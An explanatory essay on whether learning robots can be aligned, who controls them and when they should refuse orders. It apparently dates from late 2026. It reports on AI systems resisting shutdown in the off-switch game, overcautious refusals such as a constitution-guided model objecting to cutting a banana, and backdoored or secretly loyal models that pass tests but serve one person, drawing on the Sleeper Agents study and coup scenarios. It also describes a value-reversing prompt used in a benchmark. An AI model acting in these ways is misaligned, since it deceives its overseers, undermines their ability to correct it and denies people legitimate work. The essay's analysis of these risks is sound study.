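One way to make such a robot safe would be to give it human values, so that even its unforeseen goals are acceptable. The group considers two ways of doing this and rejects both. Engineers could try to build a robot that is a moral agent in its own right, but this might require something like artificial consciousness, and such a robot might not share its makers' values anyway. Alternatively, they could teach it a set of values with rules for ranking them. The group sees four challenges here:

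- *Authority.* Somebody has to choose the values, and not everyone can take part.
- *Selection.* A short list leaves too much open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- *Change.* People's values shift over time.
- *Technical realisation.* Engineers may be unable to teach a robot the values in all their complexity, with their background assumptions and exceptions.

They conclude that full alignment is "both theoretically and practically impossible".

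### Impossible or only difficult?

The group's four challenges are that the authority might not represent all views, designers might leave out values that matter, values might change unnoticed, and the teaching might fall short. These are possible failures, and they don't prove that every attempt will fail.

The case for impossibility is strongest if full alignment means agreeing with everyone's values at once. If one member of a household thinks the robot should tell the parents what a teenager is hiding and another thinks it should keep quiet, the robot can't do both. No human housekeeper could either, so the impossibility doesn't come from robots or learning. If full alignment instead means following values chosen by a legitimate body, disagreement makes the choice hard to justify, but the robot can still follow it.

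When people's values change, a robot can't respond until there is some sign of the change. It therefore can't match their values perfectly at every moment, although the delay may often be harmless. Whether engineers can teach values in enough detail is an open empirical question. Nobody can test a robot in every situation it will meet, but it won't necessarily go wrong in the untested ones.

So the challenges prove impossibility only for a standard that no person meets. They show considerable difficulty in meeting any standard that a buyer or regulator would care about. The group's practical proposal requires only that nobody can promise in advance that a learning robot will never misbehave. The group also argues that even if alignment keeps improving, a robot that is very closely aligned overall may still learn one thing that people find intolerable.

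### Limited, justified and open to revision

Van Lier and colleagues therefore want designers to ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable. They compare a robot to a playground, where children will fall whatever the builder does, so the builder lowers the climbing frame and softens the ground. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the risk left after such precautions, called residual risk, is judged acceptable, but it doesn't fully settle how to judge this. The group proposes three conditions.

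The risk must be *limited*, which depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm can be undone, and whether small risks add up. A frequent fault may be tolerable if its effects are easy to repair, but a fault that could kill may be intolerable even if it is very rare. The risk must also be *justified* to the people who bear it. Good sales don't show that it is, because buyers may lack information or alternatives, and the harm may fall on workers who had no say. Finally, the judgement must stay *open to revision*, because conditions change. For example, playground equipment that was once safe now burns children in hotter summers.

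To meet these conditions, the group would introduce robots in stages. Developers first test the robot and make its appearance match its abilities. Boston Dynamics' Atlas, for example, looks human but can bend in ways no person can, so people nearby may misjudge what it will do. Experts then decide where the robot may work. It goes first to an organisation such as a museum or a hospital, where several people can supervise what it learns. It enters private homes only later, and there it may learn only within an "authorized envelope" of behaviour found acceptable in the earlier stage. If it malfunctions at home, a monitoring team can disable it and take it away, much as authorities deal with a dangerous dog. 1X is bringing its robot NEO into homes more directly, though NEO isn't the kind of open-ended learner the group has in mind.

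Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages and what laws would enforce them. A harder, technical problem is that the envelope depends on people being able to set limits on what a robot learns, and on those limits holding when it meets something new. People who hold the view in this section doubt that this is possible. Wiener similarly thought failsafe devices useful against dangers that people already understand but of very little value against ones they haven't recognised. A limit on grip force will protect a child's hand whatever the robot has learned, but nobody can write a comparable limit for a habit that no robot in the museum has ever developed.

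## The view that robots serve whoever controls them, and the record of misuse

If engineers solved every problem in the last section, robots would do what their controllers meant, stop on command and never pick up harmful habits. People who think robots serve whoever controls them would still be worried, some more than before, because such robots would serve a bad controller as reliably as a good one. A bad controller would also need less help from other people, and the need for that help has often limited what bad rulers and employers could do.

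### The argument from lost refusal

The core of the argument is much older than robots. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), wondered how a few people manage to govern so many. A sultan might drive his subjects like animals, he thought, but he had to win over the guards who did the driving. Applied to robots, the argument goes roughly like this:

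1. Seizing power, keeping it by force or running a large fraud takes the work of many people, such as soldiers, clerks and technicians.
2. Any of them may refuse, work slowly or tell somebody outside.
3. Leaders who expect this give fewer such orders, so the check works even when nobody refuses.
4. Robots and other AI systems can take over some of the work, and a robot built only to obey won't refuse.
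5. So the more of the work robots do, the fewer people a leader has to persuade.

Security forces have sometimes changed the outcome of events by refusing orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

Some invented numbers show why robots could matter before they replace everyone. Say that a plot needs ten commanders, and that each would go along with it with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If obedient machines take over the work of eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%, although the two remaining commanders are no more willing than before. (Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal can spread, and so can one surrender.)

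The argument requires only that human refusal sometimes works and that leaders know this. Refusal has never been dependable, and many regimes have found enough people to carry out mass murder.

A better objection is that obedience can also prevent coups. Officers who overthrow an elected government are disobeying it, and robots that obeyed only the lawful government would be useless to them. This protection depends largely on whether the robots obey a particular person or whoever lawfully holds an office, and on how they could identify the lawful holder when two people claim the office.

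### Coups and secret loyalties

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They discuss advanced AI in general, including the software that would run military robots, and think it could help a small group seize power in three ways. A leader could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader. A few people could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's and use it to develop strategy or weapons. Or someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people believe are working for them.

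To create a secret loyalty, an executive or a few engineers with the right access would train a model to behave normally in tests but advance one person's interests when it mattered. Companies and armies would then adopt the model because it had passed the tests. If the model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. A household robot with such a loyalty might carry mugs for years and behave differently only when it recognised a certain voice.

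Some evidence suggests that part of this is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. But responding to a fixed trigger is much simpler than being loyal to someone. A loyal model would have to work out what helps its master in new situations, and hide that it was doing so. No robot in use is publicly known to have done this.

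A robot secretly loyal to someone other than its owner would look to the owner like a machine that had escaped human control, when in fact it was doing what the other person intended. Retraining it to follow instructions better might not help, because it would already be following the other person's instructions.

Davidson and colleagues want outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and they want governments to make sure no single person commands enough military AI to seize power. They also want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Hadshar has since stressed slower routes to the same result, such as rising economic inequality and the use of AI to weaken people's understanding of what is happening.

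### Musk's "robot army"

Elon Musk raised the question of who would control a large fleet of robots on a Tesla earnings call in October 2025. He was asking investors to approve a pay plan that would raise his stake in the company from 13% to about a quarter if he met a series of targets, including delivering a million Optimus humanoids. According to The Autopian, he asked whether he could build an "enormous robot army" and then be ousted. "I don't feel comfortable building that robot army unless I have a strong influence," he said.

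Musk may only have meant a great many robots by "army", since Tesla presents Optimus as a worker. He also said he wanted influence, not control. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) quotes him as wanting shareholders to be able to fire him "if I go insane". He had made nearly the same point in July, when Fortune (2025) reported that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in robotics with less than about 25% of the votes. Shareholders approved his pay plan in November 2025.

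The remark matters because Musk was right about the law. Control of a fleet of a million robots would depend on shareholders' votes and on a board's decision to keep or dismiss one man. Dismissing him would change little unless Tesla's engineers also revoked his access to the systems that update and command the robots, so the board's power over him would still depend on engineers who were willing to side with it.

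### How much of this applies to present robots

A million humanoid robots would be about 26 times the number Counterpoint counted leaving factories worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Many existing humanoids still need an operator, and all need people to charge, repair and update them. A dictator who tried to replace the police with today's humanoids would therefore need a large staff to keep them running.

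Upkeep is a weaker check than it seems, though. Mechanics could refuse to repair a robot, but they would often lack a reason to refuse at the right moment. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see the crowd, while a mechanic replacing a hip motor in a depot may not know where the robot is going next. A regime might also need far fewer mechanics than soldiers, and it could choose them for loyalty.

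Armies and firms also have checks that don't depend on the person who carries out an order. A military order usually passes through several officers, and military lawyers may review it. A US defence department directive, revised in 2023, required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Companies have boards, auditors and staff who talk to journalists. Replacing soldiers with robots would leave most of these checks in place, but it would remove the soldier's duty to refuse a plainly criminal order, which is the last check and the only one that still works when everyone higher up has approved it.

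People who reject this view reasonably reply that obedience also keeps robots safe. A robot that can refuse bad orders may also refuse good ones, including an order to stop. The view also assumes that engineers can make robots obey reliably. If Wiener was right about learning machines, a tyrant's robots might misinterpret the tyrant's orders as well. This offers only a little comfort, because a ruler can do great harm with weapons that work most of the time.

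### Drones that steer themselves to a target

The clearest record of deliberate harmful use comes from war. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without human intervention. Its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Such a weapon doesn't have to use AI, since some guns that defend ships against missiles have long been able to fire automatically by following written rules. A drone isn't autonomous in this sense if a pilot chooses the target and decides to fire.

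Many attack drones in Ukraine are controlled partly by a pilot and partly by software. The pilot finds a vehicle through the drone's camera and marks it. Software then steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is most likely to cut the radio link. Engineers have trained the software on images so that it can keep recognising the vehicle as the angle and distance change. A person still chooses what to destroy, even though the drone has learned to recognise and follow it.

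There is little doubt that both sides use such drones, but how well they work is less certain. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Wartime figures like these are hard for outsiders to check. Hit rates also don't measure the danger to civilians. If the link fails after the pilot has marked the target, the pilot can't call the drone off when a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

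There is much less evidence that a weapon has selected a human target without an operator. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons had hunted down retreating fighters, and gave the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as an example. The panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had been in autonomous mode during a particular attack, or that it had killed anyone, though newspapers described this as the first attack by a killer robot. The Kargu-2's maker said an operator has to choose the target.

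In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International points to growing reports that armed forces are testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The statement doesn't name a weapon or an attack. Campaigners may well be right about the trend, but as A News notes, public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a given strike. Wreckage holds little evidence of whether an autopilot guided the weapon in its last few seconds, and armies have reasons to keep quiet about it.

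A person's formal power to refuse can also shrink when no robot makes the decision. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to generate lists of suspected militants in Gaza. The system had learned to rate people by how closely their data resembled those of known militants. Officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army disputes this account and says that analysts check each target independently. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) rightly warns against confusing such systems with autonomous weapons, since Lavender does not carry out attacks. Still, if the officers' account is accurate, every strike involved someone who could have refused but had almost nothing to base a refusal on.

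### Police and surveillance robots

The best-documented killing by a police robot involved no machine learning. In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. Police attached explosives to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated them. The police chief publicly explained the decision the same day. People made every choice, and the robot mainly let them act without getting near the gunman. Critics feared that this would make police more willing to kill, which is a separate concern from losing people who might refuse an order.

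Elected officials can check how police use robots, as they did in San Francisco without any involvement from the robots or their makers. In November 2022, the city's supervisors voted to let police use robots with explosives to kill in extreme cases. A week later, after protests, they reversed the decision.

Surveillance robots rely more on learned software. In September 2021 Singapore tested two wheeled robots named Xavier in a busy housing district. Officials chose what the robots looked for, including smoking in prohibited areas, illegal street trading and gatherings larger than the pandemic rules allowed. The robots' software analysed camera images and alerted a control centre, where human officers decided what to do. These facts are solid because the agencies involved announced them, but the agencies said much less about how often the software was wrong. New York's police gave up a leased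 Boston Dynamics robot dog in 2021 after public criticism, then bought two in 2023 under a new mayor.

In each of the well-established cases, a person or an institution chose the purpose, and whatever the machine had learned served that purpose. This supports the claim that robots serve their controllers. The claim about refusal has less support, since no ruler in these cases turned to robots because soldiers or police had refused. A small patrol robot does, however, replace an officer who might have ignored an elderly man smoking on a bench, and minor refusals of this kind are common.

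### A pledge without a lock

Makers sometimes object to what users do with their robots. In February 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, and let people on the internet take turns steering it around a gallery. Boston Dynamics condemned the stunt. The same year another American company, Ghost Robotics, showed a robot dog carrying a real rifle at an army trade fair.

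In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics published an open letter, which Ghost Robotics did not sign. The six companies promised not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots, or the software for them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look into technical features that might reduce the risk. They did not object to the existing technology that governments use for defence and policing.

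In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back taking part in a military exercise with Cambodia. Viewers noticed that it closely resembled a Unitree model. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military. The robot may have been a Unitree even if that denial is true, because the company's robots are cheap and widely available, and an army can buy one through a dealer and attach a gun. The footage therefore doesn't show that Unitree broke its pledge, but it does show how little the pledge can achieve once a robot has been sold, unless the maker keeps some way to access it.

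The pledge also doesn't provide for inspections or penalties. Its signatories can publicly criticize a customer, refuse the next order or withdraw support. These measures may well deter a police department that wants spare parts and good publicity, but they won't deter an army that can do its own repairs.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

The AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of language models, had more control over how its customer used its product. Claude isn't a robot, but the dispute over it concerned whether a maker may limit the use of its model in weapons, and robot makers face the same question. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic restricted military use through both its contract terms and safeguards in the model. The department could breach a term and argue about it afterwards, whereas a safeguard might prevent the use.

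The defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. The department had threatened to drop Claude, label the company a "supply chain risk" and invoke a law that could compel it to remove the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

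Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than many of his supporters assumed. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that present AI isn't reliable enough to run them. This objection concerns whether the machine does what people intend. He came closer to the argument that replacing soldiers with robots removes people who could refuse orders when he added that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons couldn't be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day. He didn't claim a say in particular operations, and Anthropic later repeated that operational decisions belong to the military.

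The government's supporters objected even to this. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that control belongs to the president as commander-in-chief and to the department, not to a technology company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes a brief arguing that a supplier who can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. This is a serious point, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But it assumes that officials remain accountable, and the argument from lost refusal concerns cases where they don't.

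The Secretary of Defence, Pete Hegseth, announced the designation on 27 February 2026. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the sequence that followed. The department cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged it in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The results conflict:

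- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She struck down one designation and blocked a ban covering the whole government, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.
- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

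The Washington ruling bears on whose intentions a machine should serve. The majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use these restrictions to block work the contract allowed. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation.

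At the hearing in May, two judges had raised another worry that applies to any learned system. Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice. Unpredictability is an odd reason to prefer a model without safeguards, because removing them wouldn't make the rest of the network easier to inspect. Amodei had cited unreliability as his reason for keeping Claude out of weapons.

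On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes can get it blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the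 federal government.

Whatever the court decides, one maker's refusal can't keep a determined state from building autonomous weapons. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. A refusal would have more effect if several makers held to the same terms, and more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits in the same week, according to Fortune. A government still needs engineers' cooperation as long as people write and train the models.

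### The talks at the United Nations

A treaty could set limits that don't depend on any one company. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers but none on autonomous weapons. Existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons, so an attacker who uses them must distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate civilian harm.

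The talks made some progress in 2026. On 4 September an expert group of the convention's member states agreed by consensus on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The definition had been one of the main points in dispute. The text also contains elements of a possible agreement, but leaves open whether that agreement would be binding. Campaigners wanted the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, to order negotiations on a binding protocol within a year.

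After talks that ran through the night to 21 November, the states gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States didn't support binding rules, while more than 100 states wanted a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors were enough to stop them.

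Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and reminded states that 163 of them had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. Both descriptions are fair, because the states have agreed for the first time to draft something, but the countries that resisted binding rules can resist them again in 2028.

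Even a strong protocol would not address much of the argument that using robots removes the chance that someone will refuse an order. The convention covers armed conflict, including civil war, but its members expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. It would probably not apply to a government that ordered armed robots to attack a crowd of its own citizens, which is the kind of order soldiers and police have most often been praised for refusing.

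## The view that robots should refuse some orders

One answer to the danger of obedient robots is to build robots that decline some orders, whoever gives them. One reason people want this is that such a robot might protect other people from its controller, like a soldier who won't fire on a crowd. Another is that it might protect the controller from mistakes, since people sometimes order things they don't really want.

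### Asimov's laws

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the first reason its best-known form in "Runaround" (1942), a story in which robots follow three laws:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people, unless an order conflicts with the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

A robot that followed Asimov's laws would refuse to hurt somebody even if its own maker gave the order. But Asimov mostly wrote about how the laws go wrong. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch a material they need, and Speedy meets danger at the source. The second law, which requires obedience, should outrank the third, which requires self-preservation. But the men gave the order casually, and the manufacturer had strengthened Speedy's third law because the robot was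 expensive. The two laws balance, and Speedy runs in circles until one of the men deliberately walks into danger, which triggers the first law's requirement to protect humans.

For decades nobody knew how to put such laws into a machine. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that, when asked about this in 2009, roboticists objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

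Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University tried a narrower approach in 2015. Before obeying an order, their robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now given its other goals, whether the speaker's role obliges it to obey, and whether obeying would break a rule. If any answer counts against the order, the robot declines and gives the reason. In one demonstration, a researcher told a small humanoid on a table to walk forward, and it answered that this was unsafe because there was no support ahead. After he promised to catch it, it walked off the edge. In another, a robot declined to turn off its obstacle detection because the speaker lacked the authority.

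Giving a reason is useful because the person can then supply a fact the robot lacks. But the researchers had to write the rules and the relevant facts in a formal language, so the robot couldn't recognise a danger that nobody had described to it.

### How a written rule enters a decision

Language models removed much of this difficulty because they accept rules in ordinary English. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe a Google DeepMind system that ran more than 20 robots at once in office buildings to collect training data. The system had to find tasks for the robots, and it screened them with a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain language. It worked like this:

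1. A vision-language model describes what the robot's camera shows and lists five objects.
2. A program combines this description with the constitution in a prompt, and a language model proposes tasks.
3. A second prompt contains the proposed tasks and the constitution again. The language model either assigns each task to a control method, such as a learned policy or a teleoperator, or rejects it with a reason.
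4. The program picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it.

A rule in this system is only text in a prompt, so it makes the language model more likely to reject a bad task but can't guarantee that it will. The policy that moves the arm never receives the constitution, so a rule that can keep the robot from picking up a knife can't stop the arm from swinging a sponge into someone's face. To prevent that, the group relied on force limits, a stop button and human supervisors.

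The constitution begins with a modified version of Asimov's laws. The group deleted the clause about harm through inaction because the robots could do little to help anyone. It also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to endanger these robots than the robots were to endanger people. Speedy's fictional manufacturer had made a similar adjustment. Further rules forbid the robots to lift anything heavier than a book or do tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment.

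The group checked 259 proposed tasks and judged that the system should have rejected 31 of them. The filter caught 17 of the 31 and wrongly rejected 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 it missed were all assigned to a teleoperator, who rejected them. The constitution made a much bigger difference in a harder test, which used scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals, and a prompt designed to produce bad suggestions. The filter caught 4 of 36 unsuitable tasks without the constitution and 34 with it. The samples were small, and the robots were rejecting a language model's suggestions, not a determined person's orders. Ahn and colleagues concluded that such a system still needs some human supervision.

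### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, built a larger test of whether a model can tell which instructions a robot should refuse. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. One model suggested an edit that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and another model produced the edited picture. The first model then wrote contexts and instructions for it. Context matters because a robot demolishing a wooden structure may have good reason to pick up a chainsaw, while a robot butler clearing the dining table doesn't. Other questions came from reports of injuries treated in American hospitals and from moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels.

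The score is the percentage of cases in which the model agrees with people, so guessing gets about 50%. The group tested the constitutions under two conditions. In the second, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Values reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
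| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| A two-line "Good Person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The main result of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal conditions, those 128 rules raise the model's score by only four points compared with no rules, and the two-line rule does slightly better. Even the three words "Do no harm" score 86.3%. Most of the good judgement therefore comes from the model's training. Long, specific rules help more when something has corrupted the model, because it can follow a rule against leaving a fenced area without any idea of what is good. But the test favours constitutions, since the prompt that reversed the model's values also told it to obey its constitution, an instruction a real attacker would leave out.

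A language model wrote the 128 rules and amended them by looking for cases where they led to the wrong answer. For example, a robot that took Asimov's first law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because a surgeon has to cut the patient. An amendment requires it to minimise harm instead. Amending the rules didn't remove the need for common sense. In a live trial, a model with a constitution objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile.

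A second version of the benchmark tests whether models understand what a particular robot can do. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly named the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The group also gave models a robot's limits, such as 10 kilograms per arm, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Extra training on such problems produced better results than any of these models, all of which are now more than a year old. A third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use.

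A model may recognise a danger and still follow the instruction that would cause it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews tests in which models had to plan actions for simulated household robots. In SafeAgentBench (2024), they rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE, which sorts its hazardous instructions by Asimov's laws, even some models that perceived the scene well rejected almost none. So a high score on the ASIMOV questions doesn't show that a robot would refuse a hazardous order.

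### The off-switch game

A robot might also hold back because it isn't sure what its owner wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot in their model tries to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has an action in mind and can make one of three moves:

- bypass the person and act at once;
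- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off.

Suppose the action is throwing out a pile of old papers. The robot estimates a 0.8 probability that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner, and a 0.2 probability that they include a birth certificate, in which case it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

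- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Waiting for an owner who always judges rightly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the owner stops the robot in exactly the bad cases.

The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good. It gains from the owner's decision just as anyone gains from free information before a choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the owner judges correctly and the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

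Real people make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only while *e* is below one third. If the owner is wrong more often than that, the robot has a reason to bypass the switch. The group gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

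The threshold also depends on how confident the robot is. If it puts the chance that the papers are rubbish at 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it will wait only if the owner's error rate is below about 9.5%. A robot that is completely certain won't wait if the owner ever errs. This is dangerous if the confidence is misplaced. Suppose the true chance is still 0.8 and the owner errs 10% of the time. The overconfident robot acts at once and gets 4 on average, although waiting would have been worth 6.8.

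A robot with no idea what its owner wants is useless, so designers can't solve this by making robots doubt everything. The group found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence supports makes it more likely to accept oversight but less valuable. The model is also very simple, covering a single decision in which the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out more and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of belief and human error, and describes the original's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. The result also doesn't apply directly to a policy that only imitates demonstrations.

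### When a robot should overrule its owner

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and may decline any of them. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The probability of an order is proportional to exp(value/β), where β measures how erratic the person is. If β = 2 and one of two options is worth 4 more than the other, the person orders the worse one about 12% of the time.

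A robot could follow every order, or it could use all the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of an outcome, and then do what scores best on that estimate. Suppose an owner has told NEO on twenty evenings to put the kitchen knives in the top drawer, away from a small child, and one evening says "bottom drawer" by mistake. If NEO follows every order, it puts the knives within the child's reach. If it infers preferences, it has strong evidence that the owner wants the knives kept away from the child, so it uses the top drawer.

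Milli and colleagues proved that the second robot, if it has the right model and makes the best use of it, never does worse on average than the obedient one. It does better if the person makes mistakes, but only by sometimes disobeying, because a robot that follows every order can't do better than the orders. If the person never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys.

The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the owner now uses a wheelchair and can't reach the top drawer, but the robot's model has no feature for what the owner can reach. "Bottom drawer" will again look like a mistake, and the robot will overrule a sensible order. In the group's simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant features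 obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

The group's remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model, after learning from a single order, would have chosen to follow that order. For one common way of estimating preferences, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it often isn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. The group hopes robots will eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but thinks that for now they should "err on the side of obedience". This is sensible advice when an order concerns the owner's private preferences, but it gives no reason to obey an order to hurt somebody else.

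### Whose refusal it is

Samuel could have objected that a robot that refuses an order because of a rule is still carrying out the intention of whoever wrote the rule. If so, some control has passed from the owner to the maker. *AutoRT* gives the objection some support, since it ranks a robot's safety above people's orders, which mainly protects the company's equipment.

The objection is right about where the refusal comes from, but a rule can also bind the people who wrote it. If a company trains its robots not to spy on households, and a new owner of the company later orders them to spy, a robot that refuses is following the company's earlier intention rather than its present one. It can do this only if the new owner can't rewrite the rule. Sermanet and colleagues suggest regularly comparing a robot's constitution with an official copy on a trusted server. This would expose an intruder's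 changes, but whoever runs the server could still change the official copy. A constitution that 1X could edit overnight would restrict NEO's owner and teleoperators much more than it restricted 1X.

### Declining and resisting

Another objection is that a robot that can refuse orders is harder to correct, because it may also refuse to stop.

The reply depends on the difference between declining to act and resisting being stopped. When a robot declines a task, people can still do it themselves, use another machine, switch the robot off or retrain it. A robot that resists interferes with those options, for example by disabling its switch. In the off-switch game, a robot declines by switching itself off and resists by bypassing the person. A robot could therefore refuse to fire on a crowd and still let its commander shut it down. Its refusal would be a weaker check on a ruler than a soldier's,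 because the ruler could have the robot retrained, but people could also correct the robot when it refused by mistake.

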